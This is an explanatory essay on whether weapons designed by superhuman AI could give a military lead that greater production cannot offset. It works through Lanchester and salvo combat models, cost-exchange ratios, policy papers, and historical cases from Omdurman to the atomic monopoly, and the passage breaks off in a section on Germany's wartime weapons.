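# Could weapons designed by superhuman AI give an advantage that no amount of production offsets?

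## What would it mean for a better design to beat any amount of production?

A country can strengthen its armed forces by building more weapons or better ones. Military writers use "mass" to mean the number of weapons, platforms (ships, aircraft, vehicles) and munitions that a side can field and replace. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that better weapons could win outright if they came from superhuman weapons design. This means research and engineering on weapons, sensors or defenses by AI that is well beyond the best human teams. The first state to have such AI could gain a design lead, which is how far its best available designs are ahead of its rival's, measured in years of ordinary progress. The dispute is over whether that lead could grow so long that the rival's larger factories and forces stopped mattering.

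Beliefs about whether such a weapon is possible can do damage well before anyone builds one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn about an all-out race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work). Such a race, they write, is driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is false, states would be running serious risks for an advantage they would not get.

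### Three claims that sound alike

"Better designs will beat greater numbers" can mean three quite different things, and people slide between them.

In the modest version of the claim, a better design multiplies the value of each weapon. If one new fighter aircraft can hold off five old ones, a rival with five times as many old aircraft can match the new fleet. A multiplier can be large enough to win wars, but a rival can still offset it by building enough weapons.

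A stronger version concerns spending. Cold War arguments over missile defense produced a measure for this called the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives an example in which a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A rival that spends $100 billion gets 100,000 missiles, and the defender needs $1 trillion to stop them, even if every interceptor hits. Suppose that AI then takes over most of the design, integration and production labor, and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. Stopping the same 100,000 missiles now costs $10 billion. Production could still win, but the rival would have to outspend the defender by more than ten to one, which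 no near-equal can do.

The example is an illustration. Pimpale's actual forecast is that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile. The reversal in the example requires a hundredfold cut, so cheaper engineering labor would have to be combined with something else, perhaps a different kind of interceptor.

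In the strongest version, the leading side is immune. The rival's weapons cannot hurt it because it destroys them before launch, stops every one in flight or disables them through their software. This is the only version in which the number of weapons the rival builds does not matter at all. Even a defense that stops 99 of every 100 warheads lets ten through out of a thousand, and a hundred if the rival builds ten thousand, so it is a very large multiplier rather than immunity. Immunity requires either zero leakage (the share of attacking warheads that gets through) or a flaw common to every weapon of a type, so that each new copy fails in the same way.

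An advantage is production-proof if the rival could not cancel it by building more of what it already knows how to build. Immunity to the rival's existing weapons meets this definition. So does a spending race in which the rival must spend far more than its opponent to keep up, at least if the two have roughly similar wealth. A multiplier, which makes each weapon worth several of the rival's, does not meet it, however impressive the weapon is, because the rival can still catch up by building more.

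### The case for a decisive lead

The boldest forecasts go beyond winning a war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Pimpale's essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also requires the holder to be plausibly willing, as well as able, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues its own work, so a weapon its owner would never use does not qualify.

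A country could have an advantage that no amount of production offsets without having a decisive strategic advantage, and the reverse is also possible. A perfect shield, for example, would protect a country from any number of missiles but give it no means of governing anyone else. And a country with ordinary designs and enough factories could, in principle, dominate the world.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for a decisive military lead. He pictures superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night. If they worked on military research, they would compress a century of technological advance into less than a decade. At that pace, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses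 and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

A century of progress in under a decade means more than ten years of ordinary progress in each calendar year. At that rate, a head start of two or three years in superintelligence becomes a design lead of at least twenty or thirty years, about what Aschenbrenner credits to the American-led coalition over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also suggests that a lead of a few months might be enough. Three months at the ten-to-one rate yields only two and a half years of progress, so this claim needs a separate argument. He argues that within those months AI might jump from roughly human level to substantially superhuman, and that its hacking alone might shut down older militaries.

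Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons on the ground, and improved missile defense would intercept any missiles that remained. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow this down. But much of his argument rests on quantity. He also forecasts an industrial explosion in which robot factories turn out billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. A state that won that way would have outproduced its rival, so its victory would not show that better design is enough on its own.

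*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of advantage that an AI-enabled "superweapon" might bring, a distinction Aschenbrenner's essay mostly skips. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. Possible examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would end the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. It could come from sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose submarines, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, machine-made deception that confuses an opponent about what is happening, or a missile defense that removes the power to strike back. The paper also allows for weapons nobody has thought of.

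Hendrycks and colleagues list these as possibilities and attach no probabilities to them. The distinction is still useful, because an advantage that no amount of production offsets can fall within the lower tier. A country whose power grid and factories have stopped working cannot offset the advantage by producing more, but it could still launch its missiles.

RAND's version of the worry is the "wonder weapon", a new capability that by itself gives its owner a decisive military edge. Mitre (2025) put it first in a list of dangers presented to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on a paper written with Joel Predd. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AI finds and exploits holes in an enemy's computer defenses so well that the enemy can no longer retaliate by cyber means. The enemy would still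 have its nuclear missiles, so in the terms of Hendrycks and colleagues the strike would most likely bring subnuclear dominance. The next problem on Mitre's list also weakens the case for a single winning invention, since it starts from the observation that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough.

### Suddenness and the nuclear test

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that it implies the race is self-defeating.

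Katzke and Futerman's first condition is that the leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous. Advantage is relative, so if the gains came gradually, other states could keep rough parity by starting their own projects, and they would also have time to see the danger and interfere. Katzke and Futerman allow that slow gains could suffice if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued similarly in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 summary that new technologies usually spread. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A great power starts with far more than a billion dollars, so a much smaller jump could be enough, but it would still need to make that jump before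 the technology spread.

The other condition is that the new capability must defeat the deterrents states already have. Nuclear deterrents are the hardest to defeat, because nuclear powers have spent decades developing second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. The United States spreads its weapons across hardened silos, submarines and bombers, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to undermine such a force. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in a first strike, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible.

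The test is severe because the defender needs so little. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in the same interview that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve a meaningful victory. The defender also doesn't need to match the attacker's industry. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough. In this sense, nuclear weapons have already made much production irrelevant between the states that own them, to the benefit of the weaker side. A multiplier of five or even fifty in conventional war does not make it safe to attack a rival that needs only a few warheads to arrive.

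Several scholars conclude that the test is too hard to meet. They include the political scientists James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), along with RAND's Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear warfare Fearon cites with approval. Winter-Levy and Lalwani lean the same way. In their view, AI would bring real military gains, but a disarming strike or a near-perfect shield would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Meanwhile, the rival would adopt cheap countermeasures, such as decoys or new tactics, to make a new weapon or sensor less effective. However, Lalwani grants that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond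 it before others can react, "could really change the calculus".

Pimpale disagrees with the sceptics about what kind of obstacle this is. Pimpale argues that tracking every submarine and intercepting every leftover missile have always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive, so cheap AI labor could remove the obstacle. The sceptics think the obstacle is mostly uncertainty and an opponent who adapts, and that a bigger budget removes neither. A good part of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons is over which of these descriptions is right.

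### From a design to an advantage

Superhuman weapons design is still a projection. As of late 2026, AI does a large share of professional software work and has proved mathematical conjectures that had stood for decades. But in June, Pimpale judged that its abilities were much less mature in the other engineering fields that aerospace weapons require. Pimpale expects AI's abilities in those fields to follow the same upward trend.

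For a weapon to give an advantage that no amount of production offsets, four things have to happen in order. First, AI has to find a good enough design, which assumes that physics permits one. Second, people or machines have to develop, test and manufacture the weapon. Third, the weapon has to defeat a larger force, either by winning the spending race or by making the rival's forces harmless. Fourth, the rival has to fail to copy it, counter it or retaliate before the weapon's owner can use the lead. If these steps were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about 41 percent of the time. But they are not independent, since AI able to find the design would probably also speed up the engineering and shorten the time the rival has to respond.

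## How much better must a weapon be to beat greater numbers?

Suppose one side has some better weapons designed by superhuman AI, while its rival has more weapons of an older type. Which side wins depends on how much better the new weapons are, how many more the rival has, and how the two sides fight. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in a Russian military journal, independently worked out simple equations for this in 1915 and 1916. A century later the US Army still used modified versions in many of its combat simulations.

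### Lanchester's two laws

Side A has better weapons, and side B has more weapons. A and B also stand for the number of units each side has left at a given moment. Each of A's units destroys α of B's units per hour, and each of B's units destroys β of A's.

Now picture a gun battle on open ground, where everyone can see and aim at everyone else. The rate at which a side loses units depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

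dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's numbers change, and the minus sign marks a loss. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant through the whole battle:

αA² − βB² = constant

A wins if that quantity is positive at the start, because B's numbers then reach zero first, and B wins if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so each of its units survives to shoot for longer.

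Suppose each of A's units is 100 times as effective as each of B's, so that α/β = 100. The two sides are even when B² = 100A², so B needs ten times as many units to tie. If A has 100 units, B needs 1,000. With 1,100, B wins but loses about 642 units. With 2,000, B wins and loses only about 268.

The linear law describes fights in which a larger force cannot gang up on a smaller one. Lanchester's example was ancient combat, where two lines of spearmen meet and each man can fight only the man in front of him. The same law covers unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood in which the enemy is hiding somewhere. There the losses depend on the number of shooters and also on the number of targets, since a random shell is likelier to hit something in a crowded wood:

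dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

α and β are now rates per pair of opposing units, and αA − βB stays constant, with neither A nor B squared. The ratio of the two sides' losses is the same however many units B brings, so if A's units are 100 times as effective, B needs 100 times as many to match them.

Most modern fighting mixes the two cases, so analysts sometimes raise numbers to the power 1.5 instead of 1 or 2.

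| How much more effective each of A's units is | Units B needs for each of A's: square law | Power of 1.5 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 100 times | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

Every entry in the table is finite. As long as these equations describe the fight and B's weapons do some damage, higher quality only multiplies a force's strength, so enough of the old weapons will beat the new ones.

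### Salvos and saturation

Lanchester's equations leave out defense, because nobody shoots down bullets. Missiles are different. A ship fires a few at a time, most will hit if nothing stops them, and the target can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of this kind of battle in 1995. It works in separate exchanges of fire, called salvos, rather than a continuous stream. If each of B's ships fires m accurate missiles, each of A's ships can stop s of them, and each hit destroys a fraction h of a ship, then in one salvo

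A's losses = h × (mB − sA)

The losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships A has. The same equation with the roles reversed gives B's losses.

Suppose A has ten excellent ships, each of which can stop 20 missiles per salvo and sinks after two hits. B's ships are simple and fire four missiles each. If B attacks with 50 ships, A stops all 200 missiles and suffers no damage. If B attacks with 55 ships, ten percent more, 20 of the 220 missiles get through and sink all ten of A's ships.

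An attack saturates a defense when it contains more weapons than the defense can stop in the time available. If interceptors never missed, the defense would stop every missile up to that point and none of the extra ones. Real interceptors do miss, so some missiles get through even before saturation. A defense can therefore seem impenetrable in many small skirmishes and then fail completely against a larger attack. Better design raises the saturation point but does not eliminate it. If each of A's ships could stop 40 missiles instead of 20, B would need a little over 100 ships instead of a little over 50.

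Firing first helps A too. Say each of A's ships also fires 20 missiles, and each of B's ships can stop two missiles but sinks after one hit. If B has 55 ships and A fires first, B can stop only 110 of the 200 missiles, and the remaining 90 are more than enough to sink the whole fleet. If B has 85 ships, it stops 170 missiles and loses 30 ships to the rest. The 55 survivors then saturate A's defense as before. Firing first raises the number of ships B needs from 55 to 85, which is a large gain for A, but B can still offset it with more ships.

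### When no number is enough

All these models assume that B's weapons can do some harm and that A's can destroy only a limited amount at a time. No amount of production can offset A's advantage if either assumption fails, or if A can keep raising its capacity more cheaply than B can.

Under the square law, B needs √(α/β) units for each of A's. As β, the ability of B's units to harm A's, shrinks, that number grows without limit, and when β is zero no number is enough. This can happen in practice because many military effects have thresholds. If one rifle bullet cannot penetrate a tank's armor, a thousand bullets of the same kind cannot either. The same goes for fighters that cannot reach the enemy's altitude, or sonar that cannot detect a very quiet submarine.

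B usually has more than one kind of weapon. A tank that can withstand rifle fire can still hit a mine, and an aircraft that no fighter can reach has to land on a runway that missiles can reach. To have an advantage that no amount of production offsets, A's forces must be safe from everything B already knows how to build, and so must the bases, fuel and communications that A cannot fight without.

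A might also destroy B's forces before they fire. Lanchester's equations describe fights in which both sides lose forces over time, so they don't fit one that A wins with its opening shot. Whether production helps B then depends on what limits that shot. If the limit is A's ammunition, B can build a force too large for A's missiles to destroy, as the fleet of 85 was. If A's attack destroys a fixed share of B's weapons, say 99 percent, B can still be left with its original number by building 100 times as many. But if the attack exploits a flaw common to every weapon of a type, building more of that type doesn't help B.

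A race in capacity is different because no single battle settles it. As B adds missiles, A adds interceptors, which raises the saturation point. In principle B can always build enough missiles to exceed it, but the cost may be more than B can afford.

### What each side pays

The cost-exchange ratio favors a side that spends less than a dollar to cancel each dollar of the other's weapons.

In the war in Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed equipment worth many times their price. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an analysis published by the US Army War College, cites public records of roughly 2,800 Russian strikes up to mid-2024 with the Lancet, a drone that loiters over an area and then dives into a target. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and the equipment it destroys is often worth millions. If it takes five Lancets at $35,000 each to destroy a $3 million artillery piece, the attacker spends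 $175,000, or about six cents for each dollar of artillery destroyed.

A good defensive design can make defense cheaper than attack. Suppose a gun system costs $20 million, shoots down 2,000 such drones over its lifetime and uses $500 of ammunition on each. The defender then spends $21 million to destroy $70 million worth of drones, or 30 cents for every dollar of drones destroyed. But this ratio holds only while the drones arrive in numbers the gun can handle, so a cost-exchange ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the attack it assumes. If the gun can stop ten drones at once and the attacker sends fifteen, about half a million dollars' worth of drones may destroy the $20 million system.

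B can keep offsetting A's weapons as long as the amount it spends to cancel each dollar of A's spending is less than B's budget divided by A's. That limit is 50 cents if B has half of A's money and two dollars if it has twice as much. A side may also sensibly accept a bad ratio to protect something worth far more than the weapon aimed at it, such as a capital city.

### RAND's case for mass

If AI makes cheap weapons much better, it could strengthen the side with more of them. Burdette and six co-authors at RAND examined that possibility in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They ask how AI might shift the balance in four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They call their assessment preliminary, and conclude that the US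 military should look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, decentralized command and resilience to cyberattack.

ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the case for mass with a hypothetical battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper, simpler drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under the square law, that edge is worth a threefold advantage in numbers, so 900 drones would tie and 950 would win narrowly. By the same law, about 304 drones would be left when the last fighter was destroyed.

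The nine-to-one figure is roughly the advantage in lethality that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang in 1945. The RAND researchers suggest that this is probably about as large an edge as any side can get against a sophisticated peer.

AI could make a larger force cheaper than a better one. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, so 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. If the 300 better fighters cost as much as J-20s, the larger force wins at about two-thirds of the cost. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more to make up for worse weapons. Autonomous aircraft need no ejection seats or pilot training, and a military can store them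 for years like missiles.

It is unclear how much of the saving comes from removing the pilot. A War on the Rocks article on the development of uncrewed combat aircraft points out that most of the cost of building a fighter has nothing to do with accommodating a pilot. An uncrewed aircraft doing the same job still needs an engine, sensors and weapons of similar quality. On that view, a drone is cheap mainly because it is less capable, and designers who keep adding capabilities will lose the saving.

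The choice of equation matters even more. ScienceBlog describes the better fighters as killing nine enemy aircraft for every one they lose. If that ratio held regardless of the numbers on each side, the fight would follow the linear law, and the 300 fighters would destroy all 950 drones while losing about 106 of their own. The drones win only if the figure of nine means that each fighter kills nine times as fast as each drone. In that case, the fighters at first destroy fewer than three drones for each fighter lost. That ratio falls as the drones increasingly outnumber them, and it averages a little over two across the battle.

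The cost-exchange ratio favors the drone force under the square law, where it spends about 46 cents for each dollar of fighters it destroys, but favors the fighters under the linear law, where the drone force spends about $1.91. So the result depends on whether hundreds of drones can use their weapons at the same time. If the fighters can detect the drones first, shoot from beyond their range and withdraw, many of the drones never join the fight.

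### How well the equations describe real battles

The square law fits best when every unit on both sides can fight at once, knows where its targets are and kills one at a time. But armies hold units in reserve, fight from cover and use weapons that kill many people with one shot. In battles since 1600, the ratio of the two sides' numbers is a poor guide to who won. Biologists have also tested Lanchester's laws on ants. Fights between Australian meat ants and Argentine ants followed the square law, but fights among fire ants did not.

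Wars also tend to end before either side runs out of units, and the equations don't account for how much loss a country will tolerate. During the First Indochina War, the Vietnamese commander Võ Nguyên Giáp told his French counterpart that the Vietnamese could lose ten men for each Frenchman killed and still win. The actual ratio was about three to one, and the French withdrew in defeat.

They can also understate the value of quality, since they count only what each side destroys. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, treats the current American enthusiasm for cheap drones as a bet on quantity in a very old argument over quantity and quality. Its subtitle refers to the "virtual attrition" value of superior weapons. Virtual attrition is strength that an enemy loses without losing the weapons themselves. An air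 force that has to keep half its fighters at home to guard against a few excellent bombers can't use those fighters elsewhere, even though none has been shot down.

The more serious gap for superhuman weapons design is that the equations take α and β as inputs. They can be used to calculate the numbers needed to offset a given edge in effectiveness, but not how large an edge a better designer could achieve.

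### A much larger design lead

In the RAND example, 300 fighters would beat 950 drones if the fighters' advantage passed about ten to one, barely above the nine to one the example assumes. At 100 to one, the drone force would need more than 3,000 aircraft to win.

Much depends on whether nine to one is a real ceiling. The RAND paper applies it to a contest with a sophisticated peer, which presumably has comparable technology and can adapt. A rival decades behind in design is not a peer in that sense. The Me 262 is also an odd guide to what a long lead could do, because Germany's lead over Britain in jets was short. Both countries had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944. If a lead of months could produce a nine-to-one edge over the best propeller aircraft, a lead of twenty years might produce a far larger one. But one aircraft is weak evidence either way, and an edge in single combat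 need not grow steadily with each year of progress.

Suppose B's aircraft stay 4.7 times cheaper than A's, and B, which is nearly as wealthy as A, cannot outspend it by ten to one. Ten times the money would buy B 47 times as many aircraft. Under the linear law, B could not build enough aircraft to offset A's advantage if A's were more than about 47 times as effective. The threshold is about 2,200 under the square law and about 320 with the compromise power of 1.5. Even the lowest figure, 47, is five times the Me 262's edge.

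A could also take the easier route of making its own weapons cheaper. If A's aircraft cost no more than B's, ten times the money buys B only ten times as many, and the edge A needs falls to ten under the linear law and 100 under the square law. Under the square law, cutting the price by a factor of 4.7 helps A as much as making each aircraft 22 times as effective. Pimpale's forecast that AI will sharply reduce the cost of military hardware therefore matters at least as much here as any forecast of exotic weapons.

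If AI favors mass, as RAND found, a country with a long lead in AI can also build large numbers of weapons, and its drones may be both cheaper and better than its rival's. The rival benefits only if it can design and build good cheap drones of its own, so a large enough design lead could give the leading country the advantage in numbers that its rival was counting on.

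## Has a lead in weapons technology ever made numbers irrelevant?

History can show how large an edge better weapons have given in real wars. For each war that seems to show this, we need to know how far ahead the winner was, how much it had to build, how long its lead lasted and what it gained.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. According to Situational Awareness, the Coalition had at best about as many troops, tanks and guns as Iraq, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits this result to better technology.

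The Coalition lost very few troops in the 1991 Gulf War, but it also had the larger army. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle counts 795,000 Coalition troops and 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. Nobody knows exactly how many Iraqis they faced, but Biddle concludes that the Coalition clearly outnumbered them overall. The war as a whole therefore isn't evidence that quality beats quantity.

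Some battles of the 1991 Gulf War came closer to making numbers irrelevant. At 73 Easting, an American force with 68 armored vehicles attacked a larger brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, which was defending prepared positions. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Experts can badly underestimate a new generation of weapons. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition casualties in the war was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

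Biddle argues that neither of the usual explanations, six weeks of bombing and better tanks, is enough on its own to explain why the Coalition's losses were so low. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and at least 600 of them fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The US Marines attacked in M60A1s, a 1960s design older than the Republican Guard's T-72s, and lost fewer tanks than the US Army did with its modern M1A1s. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, Army units with M1A1s almost always lost to an American team playing an enemy with T-72s.

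That team made few mistakes, and the Iraqis made many. The Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made the tanks visible from thousands of meters away on the flat desert, and American shells passed completely through both the sand and the tanks. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. Many crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters, leaving their tanks empty as the ground attack began.

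Biddle then used computer simulations of 73 Easting to vary the mistakes and the technology separately.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
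| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When Biddle kept the American weapons the same but corrected both Iraqi mistakes, the Americans went from winning easily to losing more than 70 percent of their force, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. When he corrected only one mistake, the Americans still won easily. He also kept the weapons and both Iraqi mistakes but strung out the American formation, as a badly trained unit might, and American losses rose to more than 25 vehicles. He concludes that errors are far more dangerous against advanced weapons than they were against older ones, so advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference between two skilled ones.

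These are simulations of a single battle, and Biddle grants that they are no substitute for real events. His argument also depends on the weapons of 1991. Digging in works because thermal sights cannot detect a tank below ground level and enough earth will stop a shell. A designer far enough ahead might build a sensor or weapon that defeats a well-dug position, leaving even a defender who made no mistakes vulnerable. Biddle acknowledges that future weapons could change the dynamics of battle.

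The victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how a more mature version of the same family of weapons quickly beat Iraq's regular army in 2003 but was then of little use against the insurgency. By then, responses to the lead had already begun, such as China's investment in forces meant to keep American aircraft carriers far from its coast.

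### The Spanish conquests

Iraq in 1991 had tanks, jets and missiles, but they were worse than the coalition's. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century had steel, horses and gunpowder, and their opponents had none of these. Measured by the pace of Old World history, the Spaniards' lead was thousands of years.

The most lopsided fight came at Cajamarca, in Peru, in November 1532. Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in a town square, captured him and killed thousands of his followers without losing a man. An Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. But Atahualpa had come expecting a meeting, and most of the people with him carried no proper weapons, so the Spanish owed their victory to surprise as much as to steel weapons.

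Mexico better shows what the weapons could do alone. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out, and hundreds of Spaniards died in a single night. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city before him and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. By then, the Spaniards and their allies outnumbered the Aztecs.

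Pizarro had similar luck. He arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined him. Spanish weapons achieved less without such help. In 1536 Inca forces destroyed several Spanish columns by rolling boulders onto them in mountain gorges, where horses were no use. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and kept the Spanish out of most of their land for more than two centuries.

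Spain ruled most of the territory of the Aztec and Inca empires for about 300 years, a far larger and longer-lasting gain than any from the Gulf War. Steel and horses let a few hundred Spaniards survive battles that should have killed them, long enough to find allies. They probably could not have conquered either empire without those allies and the epidemics.

### Omdurman and the machine gun

The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, on September 2, 1898, is probably the strongest evidence that a lead in weapons technology can make numbers irrelevant. Herbert Kitchener had about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers with modern rifles, artillery, gunboats and Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns. Around 52,000 followers of the Sudanese ruler known as the Khalifa charged them across open ground in daylight, many with swords and spears. Some 12,000 of the Khalifa's men were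 killed and perhaps 13,000 wounded, compared with 48 killed and about 380 wounded on Kitchener's side.

Lanchester's laws give a rough estimate of how large an army the Khalifa would have needed to match Kitchener's at Omdurman. If killed and wounded both count as losses, each of Kitchener's soldiers was about 90 times as effective as each of the Khalifa's under the square law, and the Khalifa would have needed about 245,000 men. Under the linear law, he would have needed about 1.5 million. Neither law describes a charge by spearmen very well, but both numbers were far beyond what his state could have armed and fed, so more production could not have offset Kitchener's advantage on that ground and with those tactics.

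Tactics matter, though. In 1883 the same movement had wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, although Hicks had modern artillery and machine guns. His men were badly trained, short of water and attacked in a forest. At Omdurman, British officers worried most about a night attack, which would have cut the range of their guns to almost nothing, but the Khalifa waited until morning. As at 73 Easting, the enemy made very easy targets, so the better weapons had their full effect.

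Besides weapons, Kitchener also needed time and transport. The campaign took about two and a half years, and his engineers laid hundreds of miles of railway through the desert to carry men, shells and disassembled gunboats. The victory gave Britain effective control of Sudan until 1956.

The machine gun's advantage did not last nearly so long. In 1896 an Ethiopian army of about 100,000, most of them armed with rifles that Ethiopia had bought or captured, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000 at Adwa. In 1916, 18 years after Omdurman, Britain attacked an enemy that also had machine guns and suffered more than 57,000 casualties on the first day of the Somme.

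### The atomic monopoly

In these wars the better-armed side had weapons that people already knew how to make. The atomic bomb, by contrast, had to be invented, and only the United States had it from 1945 to 1949.

Of the roughly $1.9 billion that the Manhattan Project spent by the end of 1945, more than 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs. A better designer could have shrunk the plants as well as the bomb, since gas centrifuges, which came later, enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the main Oak Ridge process needed. But at the time, getting the bomb depended on being able to build the large plants.

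The United States also had few atomic bombs during its monopoly, with nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in the middle of 1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 people took more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 of its bombers could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither force a surrender nor seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

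Japan surrendered six days after the second bomb fell, though historians still argue over how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The American monopoly on atomic bombs had little visible effect on the Soviet Union, which tightened its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin from that June until May 1949. The United States flew in supplies and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

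This is weaker evidence than it looks. The monopoly may have stopped a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is no way to know. Washington also never gave Moscow an ultimatum backed by atomic attack, so no one knows how the Soviets would have responded. A more ruthless government with a few hundred bombs ready to use might have gained much more from those four years.

Numbers mattered even with nuclear weapons. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, American nuclear threats were most credible in the 1950s, after the American monopoly had ended, because the United States then had far more weapons it could deliver than the Soviet Union did. That advantage faded in the 1960s as the Soviet arsenal grew.

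### Germany's wonder weapons

Germany entered the last year of the Second World War with the first long-range ballistic missile and the Me 262 jet fighter, but neither changed the outcome.

Nobody could stop a V-2 missile in flight, because it came down at several times the speed of sound, but each one carried only about a tonne of explosive and often missed its target by miles. Germany fired about 3,000 of them from September 1944 on, and all their warheads together held about a third of the tonnage that British bombers dropped on Duisburg in 24 hours that October. With an atomic warhead, one missile could have destroyed most of a city, but it was the United States that developed the bomb, and no country combined the two technologies until the 1950s.

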